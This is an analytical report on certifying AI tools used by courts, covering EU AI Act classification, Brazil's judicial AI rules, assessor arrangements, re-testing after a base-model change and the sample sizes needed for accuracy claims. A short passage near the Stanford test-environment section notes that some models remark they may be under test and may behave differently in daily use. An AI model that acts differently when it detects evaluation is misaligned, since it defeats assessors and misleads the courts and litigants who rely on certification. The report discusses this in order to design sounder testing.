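Suppliers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless parts. OLGA, the Stuttgart system for diesel-emissions complaints, helps judges with large numbers of similar cases. According to the Commission, a tool that only extracts and groups the facts of such cases could be exempt. If the same product also finds earlier decisions and proposes passages for the judgment, the whole product is high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement has no effect on classification under the Commission's draft guidelines,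 so having a judge approve everything doesn't help. Courts that follow CEPEJ's advice to try generative AI first on payment orders and small claims would therefore still be using a high-risk system if it drafted the orders.

All this is the Commission's reading, and courts may disagree with it. For instance, Annex III joins interpreting and applying the law with "and", but the Commission considers assisting with either enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* dates the draft to 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it.

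The classification depends on what the provider intends the product for, and the makers of general chatbots do not usually intend them for deciding cases. If a court officially adopts a chatbot to draft judgments, the court may change the intended purpose and become the provider under Article 25 of the Act, with all the duties described below. If individual judges use the chatbot without telling anyone, it is much less clear who, if anyone, has those duties.

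### What the provider and the court must do

A company that sells a high-risk tool for drafting judgments must set up a process for managing risks over the tool's whole life. It has to identify likely harms to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design where it can, and test the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The data used to train, validate or test the tool must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

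The company then writes a technical file showing that the tool complies, although small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. The tool must be able to log events automatically. The instructions to the court must state how accurate the tool is, how the company measured this, and what could make it less accurate. The design must let judges understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

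These duties go well beyond CEPEJ's questionnaire, which includes no request for an error rate. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. One company might decide that 99.9% of the statutes its tool cites must exist, and another might settle for 97%. Both could formally comply if each justified and declared its figure.

Article 43 of the Act also requires the company to assess its own conformity, through internal control, for every Annex III category except biometrics. No notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) is involved. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical file, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers.

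The EU will soon have a compulsory public mark for tools that draft judgments, based on the provider's own declaration. CEPEJ gave up its own label because it expected EU law to make certification compulsory, although the Commission's proposal at the time already provided for self-assessment in this field. National market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's file, investigate and impose fines, but only after a tool has reached the market, and they may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to more categories, but for now no independent person has to examine a drafting tool before a judge uses it.

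Article 27 requires the court itself to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk tool. The court must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups of people this may affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the tool and what the court will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment is similar to CEPEJ's questionnaire, but it is compulsory, and the court must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, although the authority does not have to approve them.

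Registration makes part of this public. The provider enters itself and the tool in an EU database, and the court, as a public authority, registers its use of the tool with a summary of its impact assessment. A litigant could then find out that a court uses a particular drafting tool, but not whether the court used it in their case. Providers must also register exempt tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this requirement because legislators considered it crucial for public accountability, but simplified what providers have to enter.

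### The delay and the missing standards

The Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, which include court tools. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Tools already in use may have longer. Under the 2024 Act, an existing system came under the high-risk rules only if its design changed significantly, with a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Omnibus keeps a grace period and clarifies which systems qualify. Suppliers therefore have some reason to get tools into the courts before December 2027, and courts have some reason to ask a supplier how long it expects to rely on the old rules.

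The legislators said compliance was more burdensome than expected, partly because harmonised standards were prepared late. These are voluntary European technical standards. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If it uses another method, it has to prove that the method is good enough, which can be expensive.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, documenting and maintaining its AI products. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision.

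EN 18286 describes how an organisation should work and is not specific to any sector, so following it is no evidence that a tool quotes the law correctly. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies that produced the standard, says that it "changes everything", but it changes less for courts. CEN-CENELEC also call it one of the first building blocks in a set that includes work on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other areas.

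The people who write these standards will settle many questions that the Act leaves open, perhaps including how to measure accuracy, but outsiders have trouble following their work. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters to courts because judges and litigants probably have few representatives on the committees that draft technical standards.

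### Brazil's rules, run by the judiciary

In Brazil, the judiciary regulates its own AI. The National Council of Justice, which oversees how the courts are run, replaced its 2020 rules on AI with Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution binds courts, so a supplier has to meet its conditions before a court can properly buy the product.

A court that develops or buys a tool classifies it using lists in the resolution. Some uses are forbidden, such as supporting judicial decisions by predicting from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will reoffend. High-risk uses include evaluating evidence, interpreting facts as crimes, and concluding how the law applies to particular facts. Transcription, anonymisation and document summaries are low-risk. So is producing text to help a judge write a decision, if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version.

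Brazil's approach to drafting tools is nearly the opposite of the Commission's. Learned Hand, the tool in the Los Angeles pilot, would probably be high-risk in the EU and could well be low-risk in Brazil, because the Brazilian classification takes the judge's supervision into account. This spares courts a lot of paperwork for modest tools, but it makes the classification depend on supervision, which is very hard to verify. A tired judge who signs forty drafts in an afternoon has supervised them only formally, yet the tool is still classified as low-risk. The Commission's approach seems safer because it classifies the tool by its task and treats supervision as a separate duty.

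Courts register their tools on Sinapses, the council's national platform. For high-risk tools, they must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring. A national committee on AI in the judiciary supervises the system. A judge who drafts a decision with generative AI can choose whether to mention it in the text, so the losing party may never learn that AI was involved. However, the court's internal system must record the use automatically, and an auditor could draw a random sample of AI-assisted decisions from this record and compare them with others.

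The scheme's weakness is its lack of independence. Brazilian courts build many of their own tools, and the judiciary writes the rules and supervises the audits. An audit by a court's own technical staff is first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions, and an audit by the council would be closer to second-party. Unlike a private certifier, however, the judiciary can give its auditors access to confidential case files and has authority over the courts they examine.

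### Whether a compulsory regime makes a label pointless

CEPEJ argues that a compulsory EU procedure leaves little use for a voluntary label. This is true of a label that merely repeats the Act. If a scheme asked for the same risk analysis and the same declaration on a different form, suppliers would do the same work twice and courts would learn nothing new. CEPEJ's proposed light label would have come close to this duplication.

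The argument fails for courts outside the EU, such as those in Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Act may still help Swiss courts indirectly, because a supplier that sells the same tool in Lyon and Zurich will have a technical file that the Swiss court can ask to see. But a tool sold only in England needs no such file, and the English code will be voluntary.

It also fails for most of the software that courts have used longest. All four systems in CEPEJ's 2024 pilot transcribe hearings, anonymise judgments or sort and allocate cases, and judging by the Commission's examples, probably none of them is high-risk. Their providers and deployers do have one general duty, which concerns AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the AI they work with. In July 2026 legislators weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support it. A label for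 transcription could therefore add a great deal. For example, it might require suppliers to publish error rates for different accents and for poor courtroom microphones, which the Act does not require for tools that are not high-risk.

Even within the EU, an independent test of drafting tools would not duplicate the Act, because the Act doesn't require one. The Act could make such a test cheaper, because from December 2027 the supplier of a new drafting tool must have a technical file and declare an accuracy figure to the court. If the supplier declares that 98% of citations are correct, an outside assessor could draw 500 fresh cases, count the errors and report whether the figure holds. Under Quiniou's certification plan, examiners would have worked through the entire source code, which is far more expensive and might reveal less about the drafts.

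A ministry could get the same result without a label by hiring a tester and writing the test into the contract. This may be the better choice for a large ministry, since it can test the product on its own cases. A shared label makes more sense for small countries and individual courts that buy the same products and cannot each afford to test them. They would still have to persuade suppliers to take part. A supplier that can lawfully apply the CE marking based on its own assessment has little reason to let an outsider look for mistakes, unless enough courts make outside testing a condition of buying.

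## What is certified, by whom and for how long

If courts require outside testing before buying an AI tool, they must still decide what the tester examines, who the tester should be, and how long the result is valid. A court that gets any of these wrong could rely on a certificate that is accurate but doesn't apply to the tool it uses.

### Four things a certificate can cover

An assessor can certify a base model, a version of a product, the use of that product in a particular court, or the way an organisation manages its AI.

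A base model's test scores show how well it answers the test questions, for example about contract clauses. They show little about a drafting tool built on the model, because two suppliers can rent the same model and build their tools with different levels of care.

A certificate for one version of a product is closer to what a ministry wants to know. The assessor runs several hundred case files through version 4 of the drafting tool and counts the mistakes in the drafts. But if the files are typed and come from rent disputes in a large city, the result may not hold for a rural family court that scans handwritten letters. The result also doesn't show whether anyone reads the drafts before signing them.

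To certify the use of the tool in a particular court, the assessor has to look at the installed version, its settings, the court's instructions to judges and some record of what judges do with the drafts. This certificate is the most useful to a litigant but the hardest to reuse, because another court may have the same software and no rule about checking its drafts. In his feasibility study for CEPEJ, Quiniou also suggested certifying the judges who use a tool, after training them to look critically at its proposals.

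The standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Any provider or user of AI can buy the text for €448.80, put it into practice and apply to an accredited body for a certificate, according to *Droit et intelligence artificielle* (Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues, 2025), a French study of how to regulate tools that forecast court decisions. An auditor might check whether a supplier has a procedure for testing a new model before release and whether its staff follow it. As with EN 18286, the audit does not test the drafts. The certificate is better evidence about the future, since a supplier that tests its updates properly is more likely to notice when one of them makes the tool worse.

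### A new base model in March

Suppose an assessor certifies a tool that drafts cost orders in civil cases, after testing it on 500 case files in January. In March the provider replaces the base model with a newer one that scores better on public benchmarks, and changes nothing else. The product keeps its name, and the judges may notice only that the drafts read a little differently.

| Finding in January | Does it survive the change? | What the assessor should do |
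|---|---|---|
| 98% of drafts cite only provisions that exist and were in force | No | Rerun the test on the same 500 files and on some new ones |
| Summaries include each party's main arguments | No | Have lawyers read a fresh sample |
| Changing a party's surname does not change the proposed costs | No | Repeat the paired tests |
| The tool refuses to suggest who should win | No | Repeat the attempts to make it do so |
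| An alert appears when a citation matches no official source | Partly | Plant false citations in the new model's usual format |
| Case files stay on servers in the country | Only if the new model runs in the same place on the same terms | Read the new hosting contract |
| The statute collection is complete and current | Yes, but the finding is two months old | Check recent amendments |
| Judges can switch the tool off | Yes | Look at the interface |
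| The provider has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | Ask for the provider's own tests of the new model |

When a new model replaces the old one, every finding about the text of the drafts lapses, even if the new model is better on average. Suppose each model gets 10 of the 500 drafts wrong, an error rate of 2%. The old model's errors were invented provisions, which the alert catches. The new model cites real provisions that do not support the point, and the alert misses these errors. Judges who have learned to look for invented provisions may miss them too.

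The totals also vary by chance. Ten errors in 500 drafts are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 3.6%, so a rise to 13 errors would not establish that the new model is worse. Comparing the two models draft by draft on the same files is more informative.

The cost of the March tests depends largely on how well the assessor prepared the January ones. Hyde and colleagues recommend writing an evaluation plan before developers build a feature. The plan sets out the task, the inputs and outputs, the origin of the test data, the measure of success and the procedure, so somebody else can repeat the evaluation. A program can recount the invented citations overnight, but the researchers note that people still have to score summaries, which is much more expensive. They also give a rule of thumb of about a hundred examples for each value of any factor that may affect performance. A tool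 for five types of case would need about 500 files before anyone varied the court or the quality of the scans, and the researchers acknowledge that legal data on this scale are hard to get.

An assessor who cannot repeat every check at once could rank the risks using the study's method, which scores each possible failure from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 4 for likelihood. A new model that sometimes reverses the winner and the loser would be assessed before one that sometimes formats a date wrongly, even if the date errors are far more common.

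For some systems, Quiniou counted the initial learning model among the fixed elements that a lasting certificate could cover, but in this example the model is what changes. He worried about systems that keep evolving by themselves, whereas here somebody at the supplier decides to change the model on a particular day. That is much easier to regulate, because that person can be required to announce the decision.

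The following rules would deal with most cases:

- The certificate names the version of the base model, the standing instructions, the data sources and the task. It expires after twelve months, or earlier if any of these changes. Adding new statutes from the same official source does not count as a change.
- The provider gives the court and the assessor thirty days' notice and keeps the old version running until the new one passes. It can make an urgent security repair immediately if it gives notice the same day.
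- After a change, the assessor repeats only the tests that the change could affect. A full assessment follows when the twelve months are over.
- If an untested change goes live, the assessor suspends the certificate. If the new version fails and the provider does not restore the old one, or if the provider hid the change, the assessor withdraws it.
- The assessor publishes the certificate's current status, and the court records which version produced each draft, so that it can later find the orders a faulty version helped to write.

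The exact periods are a matter of judgement. A shorter notice period would let courts use better models sooner, but a longer one would give the assessor time for tests that need human readers.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) recommends that American courts' contracts require notice of material model changes and security incidents. It also recommends that courts record the model and version behind each result, because next month's update may make the result impossible to reproduce. A provider that rents its base model can give such notice only if the model's owner warns it first, so the provider's contract with the owner needs the same term. The owner may also retire the old model before the tests are finished. The court should decide in advance whether it would then switch the tool off or knowingly use an uncertified version.

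### Five ways of assessing a tool

Quiniou compared five arrangements for certifying court AI. The table builds on his comparison and applies it to a drafting tool.

| Who assesses | Cost | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Lowest for the court | Complete | Knows the software, may know little about judging | Profits from a pass |
| A public body | High, though application fees could cover it | Needs a legal power or a contract to see code and data | Knows the law, has to recruit engineers | May assess the state's own tools |
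| Approved private bodies | Lower per product, because they certify many | Whatever the client agrees to provide | Strong on testing and security, weaker on fair trials | The provider is usually the customer |
| An automatic monitor | Expensive to develop and maintain, cheap per check | Needs a permanent connection to the live tool | Limited to what a program can check | Depends on who controls the program |
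| A mixture | Shared, with some cost of coordination | Differs by task | Each task can go to whoever understands it | Each assessor may assume that another did the checking |

The advantage of self-assessment is that suppliers have better access to their own systems than anyone else. The EU AI Act relies on self-assessment for court tools. Quiniou thought it would also make suppliers more vigilant, but did not consider it enough by itself.

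He saw several benefits in assessment by CEPEJ or an institute linked to it. Such a body could choose the assessors, check that they were impartial, and control lobbying more closely. The certificate would also have more legitimacy, which matters if it is compulsory. Fees might cover the costs and produce a surplus for other work, such as developing the monitor. But a public body that depends on fees has some of the same reasons to please applicants as a private one, and certifiers in other industries have sometimes been lax with paying clients.

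Private bodies could start sooner, since they already have staff and procedures. They are weaker on the law, because they work largely from technical standards, and Quiniou observed that the committees that write these include very few lawyers. He also observed that one multinational may be represented on several national committees at once. In France, a national committee accredits certifiers against a standard for competence and impartiality, but Hyde and colleagues point out that a body needs this accreditation only to issue compulsory certificates. A ministry considering whether to rely on a voluntary label should therefore ask whether the certifier is accredited.

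In the March example, an automatic monitor could report within minutes that the model had changed or that unmatched citations had doubled, but it probably could not detect that a summary had left out the defendant's best argument. Quiniou also warned that if the monitor malfunctioned, a tool could stop complying while its certificate still appeared valid, and people could then challenge the decisions that judges had made with the tool. He expected the monitor to come only at a second stage, because its designers would need to learn from earlier assessments what to look for.

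In his mixed scheme, the provider starts with an impact assessment, private bodies check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ focuses on human rights and discrimination. The provider also appoints an AI officer, who then helps watch for later changes. The officer is the weak point because they would have to report unannounced updates by the provider that appointed them.

A mixture of assessors still seems best for drafting tools, but with the work divided differently. The provider would run the full set of tests and publish the results, an independent laboratory would repeat a random sample of them on files the provider had never seen, and the court would examine its own use. This costs far less than a complete outside assessment, and a provider that exaggerated its results would be at serious risk of being caught. It works only if the laboratory has access to the product.

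### What happened when a laboratory tried

Hyde and colleagues tried to find out whether two French products, JurisData Analytics and LegalMetrics, were ready for certification. Both products analysed large numbers of past decisions so that lawyers could estimate, for example, how much compensation a court might award. The team included specialists in law, economics and sociology, and worked with France's national metrology and testing laboratory, the LNE. The products' publishers, LexisNexis and Lexbase, were partners in the project.

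The first stage, mostly in 2022, was a risk analysis. The LNE's expert identified the parts of each product that used machine learning, such as the part that sorted decisions by subject, and drafted a list of possible failures, which the companies then completed. Their technical teams did not know the relevant AI standards, and some developers had regarded compliance as "lawyers' brain juice" (in French, "du jus de cerveau de juristes"). By the end, they wanted to use the method for future features, and the LNE judged them able to.

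The second stage was meant to measure how well the products worked. It began in June 2023 with a meeting at each company. The companies were then supposed to update their risk analyses and start supplying annotated data, but neither got that far. LexisNexis could not find time for the work, and Lexbase stopped answering requests after one more meeting in December. The LNE wrote "exploratory" evaluation plans based on its own assumptions about the data. It never measured the products' performance or saw how the companies tested them internally.

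Hyde and colleagues nevertheless describe certification as quite attainable. They argue that the companies had the scientific skill and mainly needed better documentation. They say the work with the LNE showed that evaluation is possible, given enough time and resources, and they call for it to be compulsory. They also argue for compulsory certification by an independent third party, although they consider it the most expensive and complex form of regulation. They object that if certification is voluntary, some suppliers can use it as a selling point while unscrupulous ones carry on without it. They think compulsory certification would also spare courts endless procedural disputes about the tools.

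The trial supports only part of this. It is good evidence that legal publishers can learn to analyse risks, but it cannot show that an evaluation would succeed, because nobody completed one. According to the study, it is difficult to say whether either product could be certified. The LNE sells AI certification, so it has an interest in the recommendation, although that does not make the recommendation wrong.

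The failure may be the more useful result, because these companies had volunteered and had nothing to lose from a bad mark, yet still did not provide what the laboratory needed. Ho and Martin report a similar difficulty in the United States, where LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of efforts to benchmark legal research products against each other. An assessor therefore cannot rely on goodwill and needs a right of access, which can come from legislation or from the contract of sale.

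Slow testing was another problem. Hyde and colleagues explain that companies soon lose interest in tests of one version because they are already working on a much better one. By the time the study appeared in February 2025, LegalMetrics no longer existed and a product with generative AI was due to replace JurisData Analytics. An assessment that takes three years will nearly always describe a tool that courts have stopped using.

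### Whether a ministry should approve judges' tools

A ministry of justice seems an obvious candidate to approve court tools, since it often pays for them. The objection from judicial independence runs as follows:

1. A tool that finds precedents or drafts text affects what a judge reads, and sometimes what the judge decides.
2. Whoever approves the tools chooses which of these effects reach judges.
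3. The ministry belongs to the executive, which is a party to many cases and wants courts to be quick and cheap.
4. Judges cannot easily detect an influence that comes from a tool's default settings.
5. So a ministry that approves tools can influence judgments without giving any judge an instruction.

The first premise is convincing for search and drafting, but much less so for transcription. Quiniou mentions the worry that AI will make case law rigid by copying the settled positions of supreme courts, and Hyde and colleagues expect that some judges will be reluctant to depart from the majority trend. AI can give a judge a finished draft, unlike the law books and office software that ministries have long bought for judges without controlling their decisions.

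How much room a ministry has to favour an outcome depends on the criteria. It has almost none if the test is whether every cited statute exists, but plenty if the test is whether drafts are "consistent with settled case law". Most of Quiniou's indicators for judicial independence leave little room. For example, an assessor would check whether search results follow the order stated on the screen and whether the tool explains how it weighs several criteria, neither of which requires an opinion about who should win a case.

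Even with neutral criteria, a ministry can influence judges by withholding approval. It might take two years to approve a tool that is very good at finding prosecutors' procedural errors, and two months to approve one that speeds up evictions. Deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a body outside the ministry would make this harder.

The third premise is true, but suppliers have interests too. Ho and Martin point out that technology firms make undisclosed choices about training and design that shape a model's answers. They also warn that an AI company with a case before a court should not be able to use the judge's prompts to revise its strategy. If nobody approves the tools, nobody examines the suppliers' choices. As for the fourth premise, published tests and records of each version would help outsiders discover what an individual judge cannot, such as a sudden change in the sums proposed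 in drafts.

The objection therefore applies to a ministry that writes the criteria for search and drafting tools and decides alone which ones pass. A ministry could still pay an independent laboratory and publish the results. Judges, perhaps through a judicial council, should write the criteria, and approval should never require a judge to use a tool. A council has its own bias, since its senior members may favor tools that repeat the rulings of senior judges.

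### The French observatory

In the French Ministère de la Justice's *L'IA au service de la justice*, a working group proposed a "trustworthy AI" label for products from legal publishers and start-ups. According to the roadmap, the label would be introduced in 2026 or 2027, with an external ethical and technical audit every year. The partners named for it include lawyers, notaries, the data protection authority and the state's digital directorate, but not judges. The group also proposed an AI observatory, attached to the justice minister, which would steer the ministry's AI strategy and monitor the ethics of how people use the technology.

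The observatory now exists. *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a Ministère de la Justice press release of 1 June, calls it independent, but it is attached to the minister, and the minister's chief of staff chaired its first meeting. It has seven unpaid members, mostly researchers, and one of them founded a company that sells AI to notaries. Its four tasks are to anticipate future uses, study the effects on judicial work, follow scientific developments and encourage partnerships with the AI sector.

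None of these tasks involves testing or approving a tool, and they do not include the ethical monitoring in the original proposal. The observatory therefore poses little threat to judicial independence, mainly because it has so little power over what judges use. This would change if the ministry asked it to award the label, since it would then be judging the products of companies it was also seeking as partners. The announcement does not mention the label, but it does say that some experiments from only a year earlier are already out of date, which is a good argument against relying on a yearly audit.

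### A test environment run by judges

Ho and Martin of Stanford propose that the American judiciary run its own test environment. The judiciary would control the interface, accounts and evaluation records, and would reach several leading models through centrally negotiated contracts. These contracts would forbid suppliers from keeping judges' data or training on it. Judges and their staff would start with public documents only. They could put the same research question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with ordinary research or a known outcome. Courts would hold regular sessions to share useful methods and unexpected failures.

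The cost appears manageable. Stanford built a similar system by lightly modifying free software. It needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people. By comparison, South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own model. A court system would probably pay more than Stanford for security, particularly once it started handling non-public documents.

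The proposal is about learning and would not by itself produce anything like a certificate. A judge who tries twenty questions on a tool that gets 2% of them wrong has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes. Trying out general models also would not show how well a supplier's drafting tool works. But the judiciary could keep a fixed set of test files in the same environment and require suppliers to connect each new version to it. In the March example, court staff could then rerun the citation test within about a day, without waiting for the supplier to send data.

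Ho and Martin also suggest that a supplier might show judges a different product from the one everyone else uses. They recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. They want contracts to limit how differently suppliers can treat judicial users. A supplier could also show an assessor a different product, so the assessor should test through ordinary court accounts, at times the supplier does not know in advance.

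Testing through ordinary accounts may not be enough if the model detects the test. Some recent models generate remarks that they may be undergoing a test, and a model that does well in those conditions may behave differently in daily use. Assessors should therefore make test files as similar to real cases as they can, and compare the results with a sample of drafts from the court's daily work.

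## Accuracy: showing that the tool does its task

An assessor with access to the right version of a tool still has to decide what counts as an error and how many cases to check. A claim that a tool is "95% accurate" means little on its own, because the figure could refer to words, names, citations or whole judgments.

### What counts as an error

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate. The assessor compares the tool's transcript with a careful one made by hand, counts the words the tool replaced, dropped or added, and divides by the number of words in the handmade version. An hour of testimony is roughly 9,000 words, so a rate of 2% means about 180 errors, most of them harmless. If a witness says "I did not sign it" and the tool drops the "not", the rate rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A tool that makes 100 errors, two of which reverse what a witness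 said, scores better than one that makes 180 trivial errors. The assessor should count errors in negations, numbers, dates, names and speaker labels separately.

An anonymisation tool can miss a name, which can expose a victim, or remove an ordinary word, which makes the judgment harder to read. A single score combining these two errors is not much use. The percentage of names found is also misleading, because a single miss is enough to identify someone. If each judgment contains 40 identifying details and the tool misses 1% of them at random, about a third of judgments will still contain at least one. It is better to count the judgments with at least one miss. At three million decisions a year, the lower end of what the Cour de cassation expects, a miss in one judgment per thousand would leave 3,000 judgments a year for human annotators to catch.

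A legal research tool can invent an authority, misdescribe a real one, or miss one that matters. An automatic citation check catches only invented authorities, so a lawyer also has to read the sources. Ho and Martin mention an order that an American federal judge's staff drafted with AI. It attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said that motions to dismiss had been denied when they had succeeded. Looking up the case numbers would not have revealed the error about the motions.

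Missing authorities are the hardest to count, because someone has to know the complete answer. In 2010 Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a dissent a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads the president can remove only for cause. Ho and Martin used STARA, a statutory research tool from their group at Stanford, to compile the same list. In under an hour it found 93% of the offices on Breyer's list and at least eight more that plausibly belonged there. An assessor who treated Breyer's list as complete would have marked those additions as mistakes.

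Summaries have a similar problem. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent whether a federal agency had answered the objections in 88,800 public comments. After 18 minutes it produced a memorandum with quotations and precise citations, but it had looked only at the top ten results of each search. Every sentence in such a memorandum could be correct even if the best objection is missing. To measure omissions, lawyers should list the facts and arguments a summary must contain before they read it, then check whether each one appears.

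### Certifying one capability at a time

The most detailed proposal for turning such measures into a certificate concerns chatbots for people without lawyers. Many jurisdictions allow only lawyers to give legal advice, mainly to protect people from wrong advice. In *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, Bonardi and Branting (2024) propose an exemption from this rule for AI assistants that have proved accurate enough. They would certify each capability separately, where a capability is a system adapted to one legal task, such as drafting a tenant's answer to an eviction claim.

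The certifying authority would choose a public set of test cases, a measure and a pass mark for each task. For example, a tool that predicts whether a court will grant a tenant's petition for an injunction might need an F-measure above 0.95. The F-measure is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the tool misses something or raises a false alarm. An assistant that interviews users might have to complete 90% of its conversations successfully. The assistant would also sort each question by task and refuse any task for which it had no certificate.

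The regulator of the legal profession could run the scheme, but Bonardi and Branting prefer an outside certifier that includes experts from legal technology, universities and ethics bodies. Developers would submit documents with their own test results to show that they had passed, although anyone with access to the system could repeat a test on public data. After certification, the certifying authority would monitor performance, and developers would have to report if real questions started to differ from the test questions.

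The pass mark comes from weighing harm against benefit. Let *A* be the average benefit of correct advice, *B* the average harm from wrong advice, and *α* the share of answers that are correct. The assistant does more good than harm if *αA* > (1 − *α*)*B*, or equivalently if *α* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If wrong advice does as much harm as correct advice does good, the assistant needs more than 50% accuracy. If it does twice as much harm, the assistant needs more than 67%. The break-even point is 95% if wrong advice does 19 times as much harm as correct advice does good.

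A strict authority would measure *A* and *B*, and a moderate one would estimate them for the best and worst cases. Under the loosest option, developers would only disclose their accuracy. Bonardi and Branting compare the pass mark to that of a bar exam, which does not require future lawyers to answer every question correctly.

The formula makes the authority state how bad it thinks an error is, unlike a bare requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. It compares the assistant with no help, which is often realistic for a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. But a court that buys a drafting tool already has clerks, so it should compare the tool's errors with theirs. The average cost *B* also combines very different mistakes. A wrong filing deadline can lose someone their home, while a wrong photocopying fee costs almost nothing, so they need separate limits.

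Some of the suggested measures are poor. The example pass mark for drafting is a score of 85 on Bleu, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference text. A 200-word answer that copies the reference but drops one "not" would score about 99, while a sound answer in different words could easily fail. The component that sorts questions by task also needs a test, because it decides whether an uncertified capability gets used. Bonardi and Branting want the authority to approve it but suggest no pass mark.

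They discuss two objections themselves. The first is that the scheme needs very many test sets, since cases from one American state may be a poor guide to another. They reply that researchers are already producing such sets quickly, and would produce more for unrepresented litigants if regulators promised the exemption. They also want courts and legal aid organisations to share anonymised cases. Their reply is plausible for English and Chinese, but less so for a small country with its own language and procedure, where the ministry would probably have to pay for the test set.

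The other objection is that language models may have trained on the public test cases, which would inflate their scores. Bonardi and Branting expected researchers to solve this soon with methods that make a model forget particular data. An authority that keeps its test cases private does not need to wait for these methods. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, however, so the authority should publish a sample of the cases and release the rest when it replaces them.

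### How many cases are enough

If a tool gets a share *p* of all cases wrong, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When an assessor sees no errors in *n* cases, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible. The highest plausible value, about 3/*n*, is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

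To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the assessor needs 299 cases without an error. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would have just under a 5% chance of producing that result. At the same confidence level, showing a rate below 5% takes 59 error-free cases, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. A supplier who tried 20 cases and found no mistakes has shown only that the rate is probably below 14%.

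Requiring a perfect score would fail many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer. One error in 473 cases, or three in 773, supports the same claim that the error rate is below 1%.

The assessor has to set the number of cases in advance and report every attempt. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test, but a supplier who could retake it 20 times with fresh cases would have about a 64% chance of passing at least once.

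The cases must also be independent. A draft that misunderstands the dispute may get all its citations wrong, so 300 citations from 30 drafts could, in the worst case, amount to only 30 observations. A clean result would then show only that fewer than about 10% of drafts go wrong. To show that a transcription tool loses fewer than 1% of negations, an assessor needs to test it on 299 negations, preferably each from a different speaker, rather than on 299 words, which would include only a few negations.

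### Unrepresentative and leaked test cases

The upper limit applies only to the kind of case in the sample. Suppose 90% of a court's files are typed and 10% are scanned handwriting, and a tool makes no mistakes on typed files but gets one scan in ten wrong. Its error rate at that court is 1%. An assessor who tests 299 typed files will find no errors, but a rural court where half the files are scanned handwriting will have an error rate of 5%.

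The assessor therefore needs enough files of each important kind. A hundred of each, the rule of thumb in the French study of forecasting tools, can show at best that the error rate for that kind is below about 3%. Checking for bias likewise requires enough files for each group of people, since a tool may perform differently for different groups.

Leaked test cases are a worse problem, because adding more leaked cases does not help. If a tool's model has already seen 200 of 299 test cases, a perfect score is evidence from only the other 99, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 3% instead of 1%. Nobody can calculate the limit without knowing how many cases leaked.

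Accuracy tests of court tools are especially prone to leaked answers because courts publish their judgments. A model may have learned the outcome of any case that appeared online before its training ended, and a tool with web access might find the judgment during the test. Testing on recent case files whose judgments are still unpublished avoids both problems.

An assessor can look for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis did this with its benchmark of factual knowledge. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that across 86 models in October 2026 the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), with an average difference of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. So publishing the questions seems to have made little difference to the scores. But the company had just removed the questions that had become too easy, and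 models may have memorised some of those.

### Recent tests of legal research and drafting

Earlier tests of legal research products are now mainly of historical interest, because both the products and the models behind them have since changed a great deal. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that leading products gave false or unsupported information between 17% and 33% of the time, although sellers had claimed that looking up real sources would eliminate invented authorities.

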